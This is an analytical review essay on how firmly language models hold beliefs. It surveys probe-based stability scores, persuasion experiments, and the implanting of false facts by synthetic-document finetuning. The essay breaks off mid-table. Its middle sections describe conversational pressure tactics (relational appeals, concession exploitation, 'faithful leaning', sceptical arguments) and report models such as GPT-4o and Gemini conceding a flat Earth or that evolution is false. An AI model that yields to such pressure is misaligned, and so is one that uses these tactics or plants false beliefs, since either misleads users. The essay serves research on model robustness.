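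A high score isn't always good, because a model that ignored every supposition would score 1 for all of its beliefs, including the false ones. Dies and colleagues therefore describe graded stability as a property to measure rather than maximise.

The toy case also makes the measure look better than it is, because one of its four suppositions directly concerns Oslo. A coherent reasoner that gave a probability of 0.95 to Oslo being in Norway could give at most 0.05 to its being in Sweden. It would presumably reject the second claim, so such conflicts should seldom reach the list. They must have been very rare in the actual experiment, where the 5,500 statements about real places covered 1,400 cities, or about four per city. A typical model's list held about 1,200 statements that it did not disbelieve, nearly all of them about other cities.

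Whether Surat is in India has no bearing on where Oslo is, so if the models had treated the facts as independent, almost every belief about a city should have scored close to 1. A model in the middle of the range averaged 0.88, which means that about 145 of the 1,200 suppositions pushed a typical belief below the threshold. The score therefore mostly measures how well a belief withstands having an unrelated sentence put in front of it. This is a form of resilience too, but it differs from withstanding a rival belief, which is what the Oslo example suggests.

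### Reading belief, disbelief and suspension

Dies and colleagues measured the models' beliefs from their activations rather than by asking them. They used a three-output probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which introduced it after finding that earlier probes did not transfer reliably. Across 16 models, that paper found that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites in a model's activations, so a statement can register as neither. Experiments that altered the activations also indicated that the directions the probe finds affect what the model writes. This is some evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition is met, at least for single statements.

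The probe scans the activations at every token of a statement and takes the strongest signal for each of three classes, "true", "false" and "neither". A further step, fitted on separate statements, converts these signals into probabilities that add up to 1. The model counts as believing the statement if "true" has the highest probability, disbelieving it if "false" does, and suspending judgement if "neither" does. The classification depends on the probe's output, not on the facts, so a model can count as believing something false.

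With three classes, a statement can count as believed even when its probability of being true is below one half. For example, if the probabilities are 0.45 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.40 for neither, the model believes the statement. For each model and subject, Dies and colleagues set the threshold *t* at the lowest probability of truth among the statements the model believed. These thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. A single borderline statement therefore sets the threshold for more than 600 beliefs, which is one reason to be wary of comparing scores between models.

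To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), Dies and colleagues wrote sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and trained a second three-way probe on 6,750 of them. They labeled a sentence neither true nor false if *x* was false, and otherwise gave it the same truth value as *P*. The estimate is the probability the probe gives to "true".

This differs from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose *x* has an even chance of being true and *P* is true exactly when *x* is. The probability of *P* given *x* should then be 1. But the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" is true half the time and neither true nor false the other half, so a perfect probe would output 0.5. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is not a normalised conditional probability. They kept the "neither" share so that a shift from belief to indecision would count against a belief.

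That choice matters a lot because much of the movement is towards "neither". Under the labelling rule, "Given *x*, *P*" can be neither only if *P* is neither or *x* is false, so its chance of being neither should be at most the sum of those two chances (5% if they are 2% and 3%). Depending on the model and subject, between 68% and 97% of the pairs exceeded this limit. Fewer than one pair in 400 satisfied all four coherence rules that Dies and colleagues tested. Most were close, since the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points per probability.

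The second probe's training may have contributed to the excess. Dies and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of all nine combinations of true, false and neither for *x* and *P*, and the rule labels five of those nine "neither". But in the pairs they scored, the model believed *P* and didn't reject *x*, so the right label was usually "true". A probe trained on so many sentences labelled "neither" might well be biased toward that label when the signal was weak.

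They also tried another estimator, which uses the sentence "*x* and *P*" and leaves out the "neither" share. Its scores clustered towards 1 in all three subjects. The two estimators still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. It seems safest to trust the ranking of beliefs within one model and put little weight on the scores themselves.

### What probability leaves unexplained

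The main experiment covered 12 post-trained open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements covered three subjects: where cities are, which drugs treat which conditions, and what words mean. Each subject also included invented cases, such as "Dostab is a scencer", on which a model should suspend judgement. Every model held between 606 and 715 beliefs in each subject. Dies and colleagues paired each belief with every other statement the model didn't disbelieve, which gave nearly 30 million pairs.

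For each model, they fitted a flexible curve that predicted graded stability from a belief's probability, then tested it on beliefs left out of the fit. The median share of the variation it predicted (R²) was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for drugs and 0.47 for words. More probable beliefs tend to be more stable, but probability typically leaves more than half of the variation in stability unexplained.

The part of a belief's stability that probability fails to predict could be measurement error. Dies and colleagues tested this by comparing that part between models, since noise in one model should be unrelated to noise in another. It was positively correlated in 99% of the comparisons, with median rank correlations of 0.23, 0.30 and 0.31 for the three subjects. When they shuffled the statements 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a median as high. So some statements are fragile for many models, and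 not just because the models think them less likely. The agreement is modest, though, as a rank correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variance in ranks.

Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. The averages were 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. Dies and colleagues suggest that a city's location is more clear-cut than a word's meaning or a drug's use. But the suppositions also differed between the three subjects. Statements on which the models suspended judgement, many of them presumably invented, made up about a third of the suppositions for drugs, nearly half for cities and about three fifths for words. Stability had no consistent relationship with a model's number of parameters or layers.

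### Challenging pairs matched on probability

Dies and colleagues computed these scores without anyone disagreeing with the model. To connect the scores with resistance, they paired beliefs to which the probe gave almost the same probability. On average, paired beliefs differed by about half a percentage point or less in probability, but by 0.07 to 0.30 in graded stability, depending on the model and subject. Each combination of model and subject supplied 276 to 356 usable pairs.

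The model first labeled a statement true or false. The user then expressed doubt in three different messages, such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" The model answered again after each message, with its earlier answers still in its context. The messages came in one of six orders, and both members of a pair received the same order.

Dies and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's initial answer across three challenges. Their measure, movement, is the average size of the three changes in that probability. For example, if the probability starts at 0.95 and is 0.85, 0.60 and 0.70 after the challenges, the changes are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10, so the movement is 0.15.

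Movement measures how much the challenges change the probability of an answer in either direction, even when the model keeps its answer, so it is not quite the opposite of resistance. A model whose probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would also have a movement of 0.15, although it ended on the verge of changing its answer. So would a model that grew more confident at every challenge, from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95.

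In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the less stable belief in a pair moved more on average. The difference was typically small, with a median across models of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words, or between one and three percentage points per challenge. The largest difference was just over ten points, for Qwen2.5-7B on drugs.

Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals lay entirely above zero. One lay entirely below, for the smallest Llama on cities, and the other 24 included zero. If graded stability made no difference anywhere, we would expect about one interval above zero and one below by chance, so 11 is well above what chance would produce. But those 11 came from just six models (three Gemmas, the two smaller Mistrals and the smallest Qwen). None came from a Llama or from either of the two models with 70 billion parameters or more. All 12 models date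 from between February 2024 and March 2025, and there is no good reason to assume that the result carries over to today's much stronger models.

A more serious difficulty is that Dies and colleagues matched the pairs on the probe's probability, whereas movement concerns the probability that the model itself gives to its answer. Within a pair that the probe rates equally, the model might start at 0.98 for one statement and 0.80 for the other. If a challenge then takes 1 off the log-odds of both, the first probability falls to about 0.95 and the second to about 0.60. The second belief moves about six times as far, although the challenge had the same force. If less stable beliefs tend to start lower in the model's own output, they will move more even if graded stability adds nothing. Yao and colleagues' experiment gives reason to worry about this, because answers with a small lead in log-odds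 gave way much more often after a bare objection.

It should be easy to check by matching the pairs again on the model's first answer, or by measuring movement in log-odds.

The challenges also contained nothing that should have moved even a poorly supported belief. Dies and colleagues say they intended the challenges as an outside test, different in kind from the suppositions behind the score. That makes the association more interesting, because the design doesn't guarantee it. But it also means that they didn't test the suppositions themselves in conversation. An experimenter could take one supposition that lowers the probe's reading for a belief and another that doesn't, have a user assert each in a separate conversation, and see whether the first shifts the model's answer more. This would test the score much more directly and show whether the dips in the probe's readings correspond to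 changes in what the model writes.

### The same test on base models

Dies and colleagues repeated the analyses on the 12 base models from which the developers had made the post-trained ones, and the internal results were similar. A belief's probability again predicted only part of its stability, and the models again tended to share the same fragile statements, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.26. Cities were again the most stable subject for most models. The causes of differences in graded stability are therefore largely in place once a model has learned to predict text, before any training in conversation or training to hold firm.

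The link with behaviour was weaker in the base models, where differences in movement between the less and more stable beliefs were smaller and clustered around zero. This might mean that post-training connects a model's internal commitments to how it responds under pressure.

However, the post-trained models received the challenges in their usual chat format, while the base models received the conversation as a plain transcript to continue. A base model therefore predicts what someone whose answer has been doubted would write next, which depends on how written arguments usually go as well as on where Oslo is. The weaker link in the base models may come from this difference in format, as Dies and colleagues suggest. Giving the post-trained models the same plain transcript would help to settle the question. If their link with graded stability survived, the format is very unlikely to be what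 weakened it in the base models.

Dies and colleagues also compared each base model with its post-trained version on their shared beliefs. Average stability was higher after post-training in 28 of 36 comparisons, though the exceptions were sometimes large. On cities, for example, the base version of the smallest Llama was substantially more stable than the post-trained one. The overall increase may mean that post-training makes beliefs firmer even when nobody is arguing, but each model had its own probes and its own threshold, set by its own weakest belief. The scores would also rise if post-training only made truth easier for a probe to read, or lowered the value for that weakest belief.

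### Shared fragility and training frequency

Two beliefs can have the same probability even if the subject of one appears far more often in the training text. The list of cities ranges from capitals to towns of 30,000 people. A large model may be almost certain of the location of both a capital and a small town, although its training text mentions the capital thousands of times as often. Since models give up stored answers more readily on less frequent subjects, the less stable belief in each pair might be the one about the rarer subject. Dies and colleagues didn't measure frequency, so they could not rule this out.

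Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, give some reason to think that equally probable beliefs could differ in how well they hold. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries and their largest cities, in open models whose training text they could search. For some kinds, a single linear transformation reproduces the model's step from the subject to the answer for nearly every example. How well this worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers occurred together in training.

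They then tried to predict how often a word had appeared in the training text. Predictions based on the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy were little better than guesses, and were typically off by a factor of about 67. Adding measurements of the internal transformation reduced this to a factor of about 8. Equal probability therefore doesn't indicate equal frequency, and a model's activations contain information about frequency that its output probabilities lack. A score calculated from activations, such as graded stability, could reflect that information.

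The case is weaker for the frequency of whole facts. When Merullo and colleagues predicted how often a subject and its answer appeared together, the internal measurements reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 10 to about 7. Dies and colleagues' matching also used a probability read from activations, which may reflect frequency. If so, the matching would have unintentionally evened out some of the difference in frequency.

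How often facts appear in training data would also explain why the models share their fragile beliefs. Their developers all rely heavily on text from the web, so a town or drug that is rare in one model's training data is likely to be rare in the others' as well. The shared fragility could also come from the wording of the statements or the method used to interpret the models' activations, since both were the same for every model. An awkwardly worded statement would look fragile in all 12 models, however often the fact appeared in their training data. Dies and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot distinguish such shared factors from real relations among a model's beliefs.

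In an earlier experiment, reported in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements in front of a true one and asked 21 models whether the true one was correct. When the 100 statements located invented cities in invented countries, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. When they came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, it stopped accepting 27%. Unfamiliar names were more disruptive than familiar ones, even though neither kind was relevant to the question. The later experiment also used invented names in some of its suppositions, so a belief's score may depend partly on how well it withstands unfamiliar names.

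They also used another language model to help find themes among the true statements that models had stopped accepting. Rare or obscure concepts appeared in 15 of the 21 models, which fits an explanation based on frequency. But ambiguous names appeared in 10, and borderline cases, such as whether a violin is a string, in 12. One ambiguous statement placed Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but most people would think of Lima, Peru. A model that is unsure about this statement has one fact that supports it and another that counts against it, which is much closer to what graded stability is supposed to detect than a lack of exposure would be.

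A proper test would require models whose training text is public. An experimenter could count how often each city and country occur together, then match pairs of beliefs on that count as well as on probability. If the more stable belief still moved less under challenge, frequency could not be the whole explanation. If the difference disappeared, the models' other beliefs would have contributed little to the original difference, and the score would mainly measure how often the words occur together. Even then, the more frequent belief might play a wider role in the model's reasoning, which the true-or-false test would not reveal.

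## Well-established facts under sustained argument

Most people would accept a correction about which country a small town is in, but no argument, however ingenious, would persuade them that two and two make five. If language models hold any beliefs firmly, these probably include basic arithmetic and the shape of the Earth. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with sixteen chat models about five facts of this sort. They define a core belief, roughly, as one that supports much of a person's picture of the world and that ordinary argument doesn't change. Every model gave up or suspended judgement on at least one of the five facts in at least one conversation.

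### Certainty, centrality and foundational status

Sokol and colleagues distinguish three properties that can make a belief hard to give up. Certainty is confidence in the belief. A person can be certain of having had toast for breakfast, although hardly anything else depends on it. Centrality is how much else depends on the belief. Someone who gave up evolution would need new explanations for fossils, antibiotic resistance and the genes that humans share with mice. A belief has foundational status if people take it for granted whenever they inquire into anything, using it to judge evidence rather than holding it because of evidence.

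The usual picture of centrality is the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of belief", which is also the starting point of *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024). Logic, common sense and general scientific facts lie near the middle of the web, and reports of particular observations lie at its edge. When experience conflicts with the web, people usually make the change that disturbs the rest of it least. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but in that case physicists eventually had to replace Newton's theory. Quine accepted that this could happen, because he thought any belief could be revised.

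Ludwig Wittgenstein instead compared some certainties, such as "I have hands", to the hinges on which a door turns. They have to stay fixed for anyone to doubt or investigate anything else. These certainties aren't unusually well supported, because a person has nothing more certain to support them with.

Testing the two pictures requires different experiments. If a model abandons a claim even once under conversational pressure, it hasn't treated the claim as a hinge. But centrality is a matter of degree, so one concession is little evidence about it. To measure centrality, an experimenter would have to compare how much pressure it takes to shift a central claim with how much it takes to shift a peripheral one that the model is equally sure of.

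Sokol and colleagues challenged the models with five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The facts these claims contradict are all certain, but not all of them are central. If Spain moved its capital, people would have to change few of their other beliefs. Evolution is central, but it is not a hinge, because the case for it rests on evidence. Of the five, only the arithmetic fact comes close to Wittgenstein's examples.

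According to the first version of the paper, models gave up the fact about Barcelona soonest and held out longest on arithmetic. We would expect this order from Quine's web of belief, and it fits poorly with the paper's claim that models treat even the most basic truths as negotiable. The revised version rightly warns against reading much into the differences, because the study tested only one claim per subject and the conversations went differently.

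### Four kinds of pressure on sixteen models

The models began by rejecting the false claim, often in strong terms. The researchers then tried to get each model to accept something that conflicted with its rejection, and chose their messages in the light of its replies. They used four kinds of pressure:

- Epistemic pressure attacks the model's claim to know anything. The user argues that it only repeats patterns from its training text, cannot check them, and so should be equally uncertain about everything.
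- Relational pressure appeals to friendship or trust, and asks the model to side with the user over the anonymous authors of its training text.
- Concession exploitation picks up a small admission, for instance that the model lacks complete certainty, and demands that the model apply it to the disputed fact.
- Meta-argumentative pressure concerns how the model argues. The user might complain that it always grants a point and then avoids the consequences, so that any further reply looks like more of the same.

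Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is evidence about the claim in dispute. Nobody gave the models a reason to think that the Earth in particular was flat. The same messages would apply equally well to a shaky or false belief, so they are a poor test of resilience.

The eight models in the October 2025 round included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Reasoner. Relational pressure was enough to make all eight concede, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on eight successors, and several were much more resistant. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the steps of the manipulation to the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was ending the conversation. In the supplement by Sokol and colleagues, GPT-5.2 conceded in none of 65 turns across the five claims, while the smaller GPT-5 mini conceded on all five.

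The most effective single request in the supplement was for the model to practise "faithful leaning", which meant grounding the conversation in the user's perspective instead of its training data. This request produced the first concession in 12 of 19 cases. The first version of the main paper lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that resisted social pressure entirely, but in one of the supplement's transcripts the model declares evolution false for the sake of its partnership with the user.

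The researchers then challenged the models that had held out, first with sceptical arguments about the models' own knowledge and then with comments on how they were arguing. All of them gave way. They tended to concede that their confidence only reflected their training text, then apply this to claims about the world, and finally give up the fact itself. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the newer models had become better at resisting social pressure and at arguing, but weren't certain enough of any claim to maintain it against an argument they couldn't answer.

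The supplement also describes what happened when GPT-5.2 had instructions to be "friendly". After long pressure about the Moon landings, it said that it had no justified exact credence that they happened, and that it would give 50% if forced to name a number. Sokol and colleagues take this to show that its usual firmness was rhetorical. That seems too strong a conclusion from one subject and one personality, though it does show that the firmness depended partly on instructions. (Whether firmness of that kind can still count as belief is a further question.)

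### One concession in five conversations

For each model and claim, the researchers held five separate conversations and counted even one concession as a failure. This rule is suited to testing whether a model ever concedes, but it makes rare concessions look common. A model that conceded in one conversation out of ten would fail on a given claim 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Over all 25 conversations about the five claims, even a model that conceded in one out of twenty would have a 72% chance of conceding at least once.

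The calculation assumes that the conversations were independent, but they were probably more alike than that, since the researchers set the models to choose the most probable next word. Still, under the rule, a model that gives way every time counts the same as one that does so occasionally. In the first version of the paper, the researchers defended the rule by arguing that a user has only one conversation, not an average of several. If anything, that is a reason to report how often each model gives way, because such a user cares how likely that one conversation is to go wrong.

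The paper's methods describe stopping a conversation at the first concession, which would also hide any recovery. At least one conversation in the supplement went on longer. After calling evolution false, Gemini 3 Pro refused to repeat the claim when the user next demanded it, and said it had been going along with the user's framework to explore a perspective. That explanation may have been an excuse, but a model that returns to a fact under continued pressure has not lost it altogether.

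The score also combines two very different outcomes. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or if it suspended judgement about the true one. Someone who asks whether the Earth is flat gets a wrong answer in one case and no answer in the other, but the first version justified combining them on the grounds that the functional outcome was the same. The revised version narrows the definition of failure slightly, so that a model can disclaim certainty as long as it still affirms the fact. It doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

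Some of the concessions may have been pretence. The definition excludes hypothetical scenarios, yet the supplement counts as a concession a reply in which GPT-5 mini accepted a flat Earth "for our purposes". It also counts one in which DeepSeek Reasoner promised to adopt the user's perspective within the dialogue, but not as a claim about the world outside it. When GPT-5.2 offered to treat the flat Earth as a stipulated premise, the researchers scored that as resistance. GPT-5.2 did add that the claim was false, which is a real difference but not a large one.

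GPT-4o went further and described a flat world in which the sun circles like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room. The first version of the paper treated this as evidence that the change had spread to other inferences, as it would in a person who had changed their mind. The revised version acknowledges that reasoning from a supposition would look the same. For example, a novelist could write the passage without doubting that the Earth is round.

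*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) raises the same problem. A model may report beliefs that agree with the person it is talking to, even though it would report different ones more consistently in a neutral context. Asking again in a new conversation wouldn't settle the matter, because the model would have no record of the argument and would give its old answer. Asking a practical question in the same conversation, without mentioning the dispute, would be more informative. For example, after a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, a user in London might ask when to phone a relative in Sydney to catch her at breakfast. If the model works out the time difference as usual and accepts that it will be night in London, the concession had little effect beyond the dispute itself.

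### Arguments that nobody can answer

Even if some of the concessions were sincere, Sokol and colleagues think a believer with a real core belief would have kept it without having a reply to the argument. When an argument leads from plausible premises to the conclusion that 2 + 2 isn't 4, the sensible response is to infer that something is wrong with the argument.

Holding on to a well-established fact under sustained argument has a long history in philosophy. G. E. Moore answered doubts about the external world by holding up his hands. David Lewis later called something a Moorean fact if people know it better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?* (the French translation of a 2005 essay), asks how holding on to such a fact differs from dogmatism. When people can't find a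 flaw in an argument, the argument may be sound, or it may have a flaw that they aren't clever or well-informed enough to see. Someone who keeps believing in their hands chooses the second explanation, which is modest about their own abilities.

An invented example shows how this depends on credence. Suppose that a reader never finds a flaw in a sound argument but misses the flaw in one unsound argument out of ten, and that the disputed claim is false only if the argument is sound. Failing to find a flaw then multiplies the odds against the claim by ten. If the reader was 80% sure of the claim, the odds in its favour fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 10, which is 29%, and the reader should now think the claim is probably false. If the odds began at 100,000 to 1, they fall to 10,000 to 1, and the reader should remain almost as sure as before. A reader who misses every flaw should not change their credence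 at all. The blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* makes the same point that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, convincingness provides no evidence.

Someone with a high enough credence and some modesty about their ability to spot bad arguments can therefore keep a belief despite an argument they can't answer, even without hinges. A model that gives way may have had a lower credence than it seemed to have, may in effect overrate its ability to spot bad arguments, or may not have been reporting its credence at all. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

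The opposing view is that a rational believer should accept the better argument, whatever its conclusion. Rinard defends a version of this view in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, using an example from physics. Special relativity contradicts the common-sense belief that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer. A rival theory keeps absolute simultaneity and makes the same predictions, but physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler. The idea that simpler theories deserve more credence is a philosophical assumption, so anyone who accepts relativity on these grounds has let a philosophical premise outweigh common sense. Rinard concludes that we can't dismiss sceptical arguments merely because they are philosophical, and must weigh their premises individually.

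If Rinard is right, giving way to a sceptical argument doesn't in itself show that a model lacks a world view. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that nobody knows anything, but it would be odd to conclude from this that he lacked a basic component of human cognition. Sokol and colleagues themselves accept that it is rational to pursue coherence in a conversation.

However, the arguments in these conversations were weak and could be answered in several ways. The argument that a model cannot trust what it learned from text relies on claims about how language models work, which the model also learned from text. Nor can a model be equally uncertain about every claim. If it gave Madrid, Barcelona and Seville a 50% probability each of being the capital of Spain, the total would be 150%. General doubt about knowledge supports, at most, suspending judgement on whether the Earth is flat, so a model that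 went on to agree with the user that it is flat was not following the argument.

That makes it even more unfortunate that the score combines suspending judgment with endorsement. Suspending judgment after a sceptical argument could be a respectable philosophical mistake, while endorsement looks more like compliance. Some newer models found part of the answer to such arguments themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accepted that it was uncertain about its own workings but denied that it should therefore be equally uncertain about everything.

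### The missing human comparison

Sokol and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say protect core beliefs by rationalising or refusing to engage, but they tested no people. Much of the psychology they cite concerns beliefs about oneself and others that are tied to identity, and people may not defend a fact about Barcelona in the same way. People probably would hold on to 2 + 2 = 4, but many would do so by leaving the conversation. A chat model can seldom do that, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried. A fair comparison would have people and models face the same number of messages from an equally persistent opponent, and would record what they said separately from what they privately thought.

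Kim and Thorne did include a human group, but it was very small. They gave models an observation that conflicted with a general fact, such as a celestial object closer to the Earth than the Moon. In one task, the model chose whether the observation was better explained by denying the general fact or by a special circumstance, such as a passing asteroid. In the other, it chose whether to revise the general fact or the statement that no such circumstance existed. The conflict was the same in both tasks, so a believer with a web of beliefs like the one Quine described should protect the general fact in both.

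GPT-4 protected the general fact in 79.5% of cases when choosing an explanation and in 15.6% when choosing what to revise. In the Flan-T5 family, the largest model protected general facts more often than the smallest when choosing an explanation (83.1% against 61.0%) but far less often when choosing what to revise (7.1% against 81.3%). A fixed ranking of beliefs by importance therefore does not explain why these models protected general facts.

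Five people did each task, on a sample of 100 questions. All five protected the general fact more than half the time when choosing explanations, and three of the five did so when choosing what to revise. The other two still protected it more often than the language models did. The difference is real, but ten people are too few to show how large it is. Some of the general facts also deserved revision. For example, one was that sharks live in oceans, and the observation against it was a shark in a freshwater lake, where a few species are in fact found. The revision task also required the model to reject a negative statement, such as that there was no mistake in the observation, which is awkward for people as well as models.

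### Arguing towards the right answer as well as away from it

A model that never gave way to argument would pass Sokol and colleagues' test, even if it couldn't follow an argument. To tell firm belief from rigidity, an experimenter also has to argue against things the model has got wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* did this with multiple-choice questions. If a model's first answer was right, three messages in a row argued for a plausible wrong option, and if it was wrong, they argued for the right one. Each message stated the supposedly correct answer and usually added an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again. They left these repeat questions and the model's replies out of the conversation, so that it couldn't see how it had answered them earlier.

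GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, fell from 55.85% to 27.32% after misleading argument. The 27.32% is a share of all the questions, including the 44% that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone argued with it. Of the answers it initially got right, GPT-4o abandoned 51.08% and kept about 49%.

The table compares the two directions after three messages. The last two rows show versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained further, one only to resist misleading arguments and the other also to accept valid corrections.

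| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.32% | 51.08% | 34.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.41% | 71.28% | 25.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.74% | 96.65% | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist | 14.35% | 6.57% | 7.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on both | 89.44% | 73.54% | 15.90 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything it was told, so its acceptance of corrections is not evidence of good judgment. GPT-4o was more selective and gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. However, how selective a model looks depends on the scale, because the difference in percentage points has to be small when both rates are close to 100%. The odds of GPT-4o changing a wrong answer were 5.6 times the odds of it changing a right one, and for GPT-4o mini the ratio was 10.8. By this measure, GPT-4o mini was more selective than GPT-4o,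 even though it was also more easily swayed.

Training Llama only to resist counterarguments cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 96.65% to 6.57%. The accuracy of its first answers hardly changed (37.38% before training and 36.46% after). The trained model also rejected about six in seven valid corrections, so its resistance had increased whether its answer was right or wrong. An experimenter who argued only against right answers would have missed this and concluded that the model's beliefs had become much stronger.

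Resistance also varies by subject. On questions about safety, such as which of several replies avoids harm, GPT-4o abandoned only 12.47% of its right answers but accepted only 26.33% of valid corrections. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones (94.16% against 71.65%). After training on both misleading arguments and valid corrections, it abandoned only 13.98% of its right answers and still corrected 70.33% of its wrong ones. A model can therefore learn to resist misleading arguments while accepting valid ones, at least on questions like those in its training.

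The results suggest that a model's selectivity does not come from responding to good reasons. Averaged over both sets of questions, when the messages stated an answer without arguing for it, the two OpenAI models corrected 78.08% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32.21% of their right ones, a difference of about 46 points. When the messages appealed to evidence, the figures were 85.78% and 40.93%, a difference of about 45 points. The arguments made the models more likely to change both right and wrong answers, but no better at distinguishing between them.

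Their selectivity must therefore have come mostly from what they already knew, rather than from an ability to judge arguments. Laban and colleagues suggested that the models they tested may be less certain of their wrong answers, and the same may be true here. Greater certainty is a reasonable basis for resisting, and it is closer to belief strength than anything the rate of abandoned answers shows on its own.

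The misleading arguments may also have been persuasive. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote most of them, and people did not rate how convincing they were. A reader who cannot check a made-up statistic has some reason to take it seriously. To test whether a model responds to good reasons, an experimenter would need to keep the recommended answer the same and vary only the argument for it, using a valid derivation in one version and a subtly flawed one in the other.

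An experimenter could also use Sokol and colleagues' sceptical conversations to challenge a false claim that a model asserts with confidence, such as a popular misconception, by raising the same doubts about training data. If the model gave up true and false claims after about the same number of turns, its concessions would reflect how it handles that kind of argument and would be weak evidence about any particular belief. If it held on to the true claims for longer, the difference would have to come from something about those claims.

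## False facts implanted by training

Apart from a few small models trained on artificial text, the models described so far learned the disputed facts from text that the experimenters didn't write. Nobody could say how often GPT-4o's training data included the claim that the Earth is round, or in what sort of document. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a false claim that it previously rejected. They then know how many documents contained the claim and what else was in them, and they can attribute any later belief in the claim to that training.

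Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Meta's post-trained model Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know whether the model would treat an implanted claim like something it had learned in ordinary training, and they called the degree to which it did so belief depth. The claims fell into four groups:

- **Events after the model's training data ended**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The model had read nothing that contradicted these.
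- **Earlier events**, such as Kansas voters approving an amendment against abortion rights in 2022. They had in fact rejected it.
- **Subtle errors**, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious errors**, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the model on the same number of documents for each claim, so that number can't explain why it held some claims more firmly than others. But they didn't control its earlier training data, which presumably contained the correct law of gravity thousands of times and the truth about Indonesia's application not at all.

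### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents written as if it were true. Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. This description can settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

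A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and generated ideas for specific documents of each kind. It wrote each document and revised it once. For each claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80.

The researchers mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages with the synthetic documents and trained the model to predict the text of both, much as a base model learns. They also put a short marker at the top of each synthetic document, which the model read but didn't learn to produce. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model brought up the claim too readily. For example, a model with a false belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug to someone who wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy.

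Some of this readiness remained even with both precautions. Models mentioned the implanted subject about equally often when asked to name something true or something false that they had recently been trained on, so the readiness had little to do with truth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used five of the same claims, reports that such training also leaves traces in a model's activations.

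Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less computation, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's internal numbers so that one subject leads to a new answer. For example, it can make "the optimal temperature for cake baking" lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only short statements, so they broke each description into single sentences.

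### Three measures of belief depth

The first measure, generality, corresponds to impact. The researchers gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. A model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

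Robustness corresponds to resistance to counterargument. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the implanted claim. In a third, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns.

The third measure, internal representation, is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein look for, though it has no counterpart among the psychologists' criteria. The researchers trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to both versions of the implanted fact. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

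| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps it under challenge | Probe classes it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
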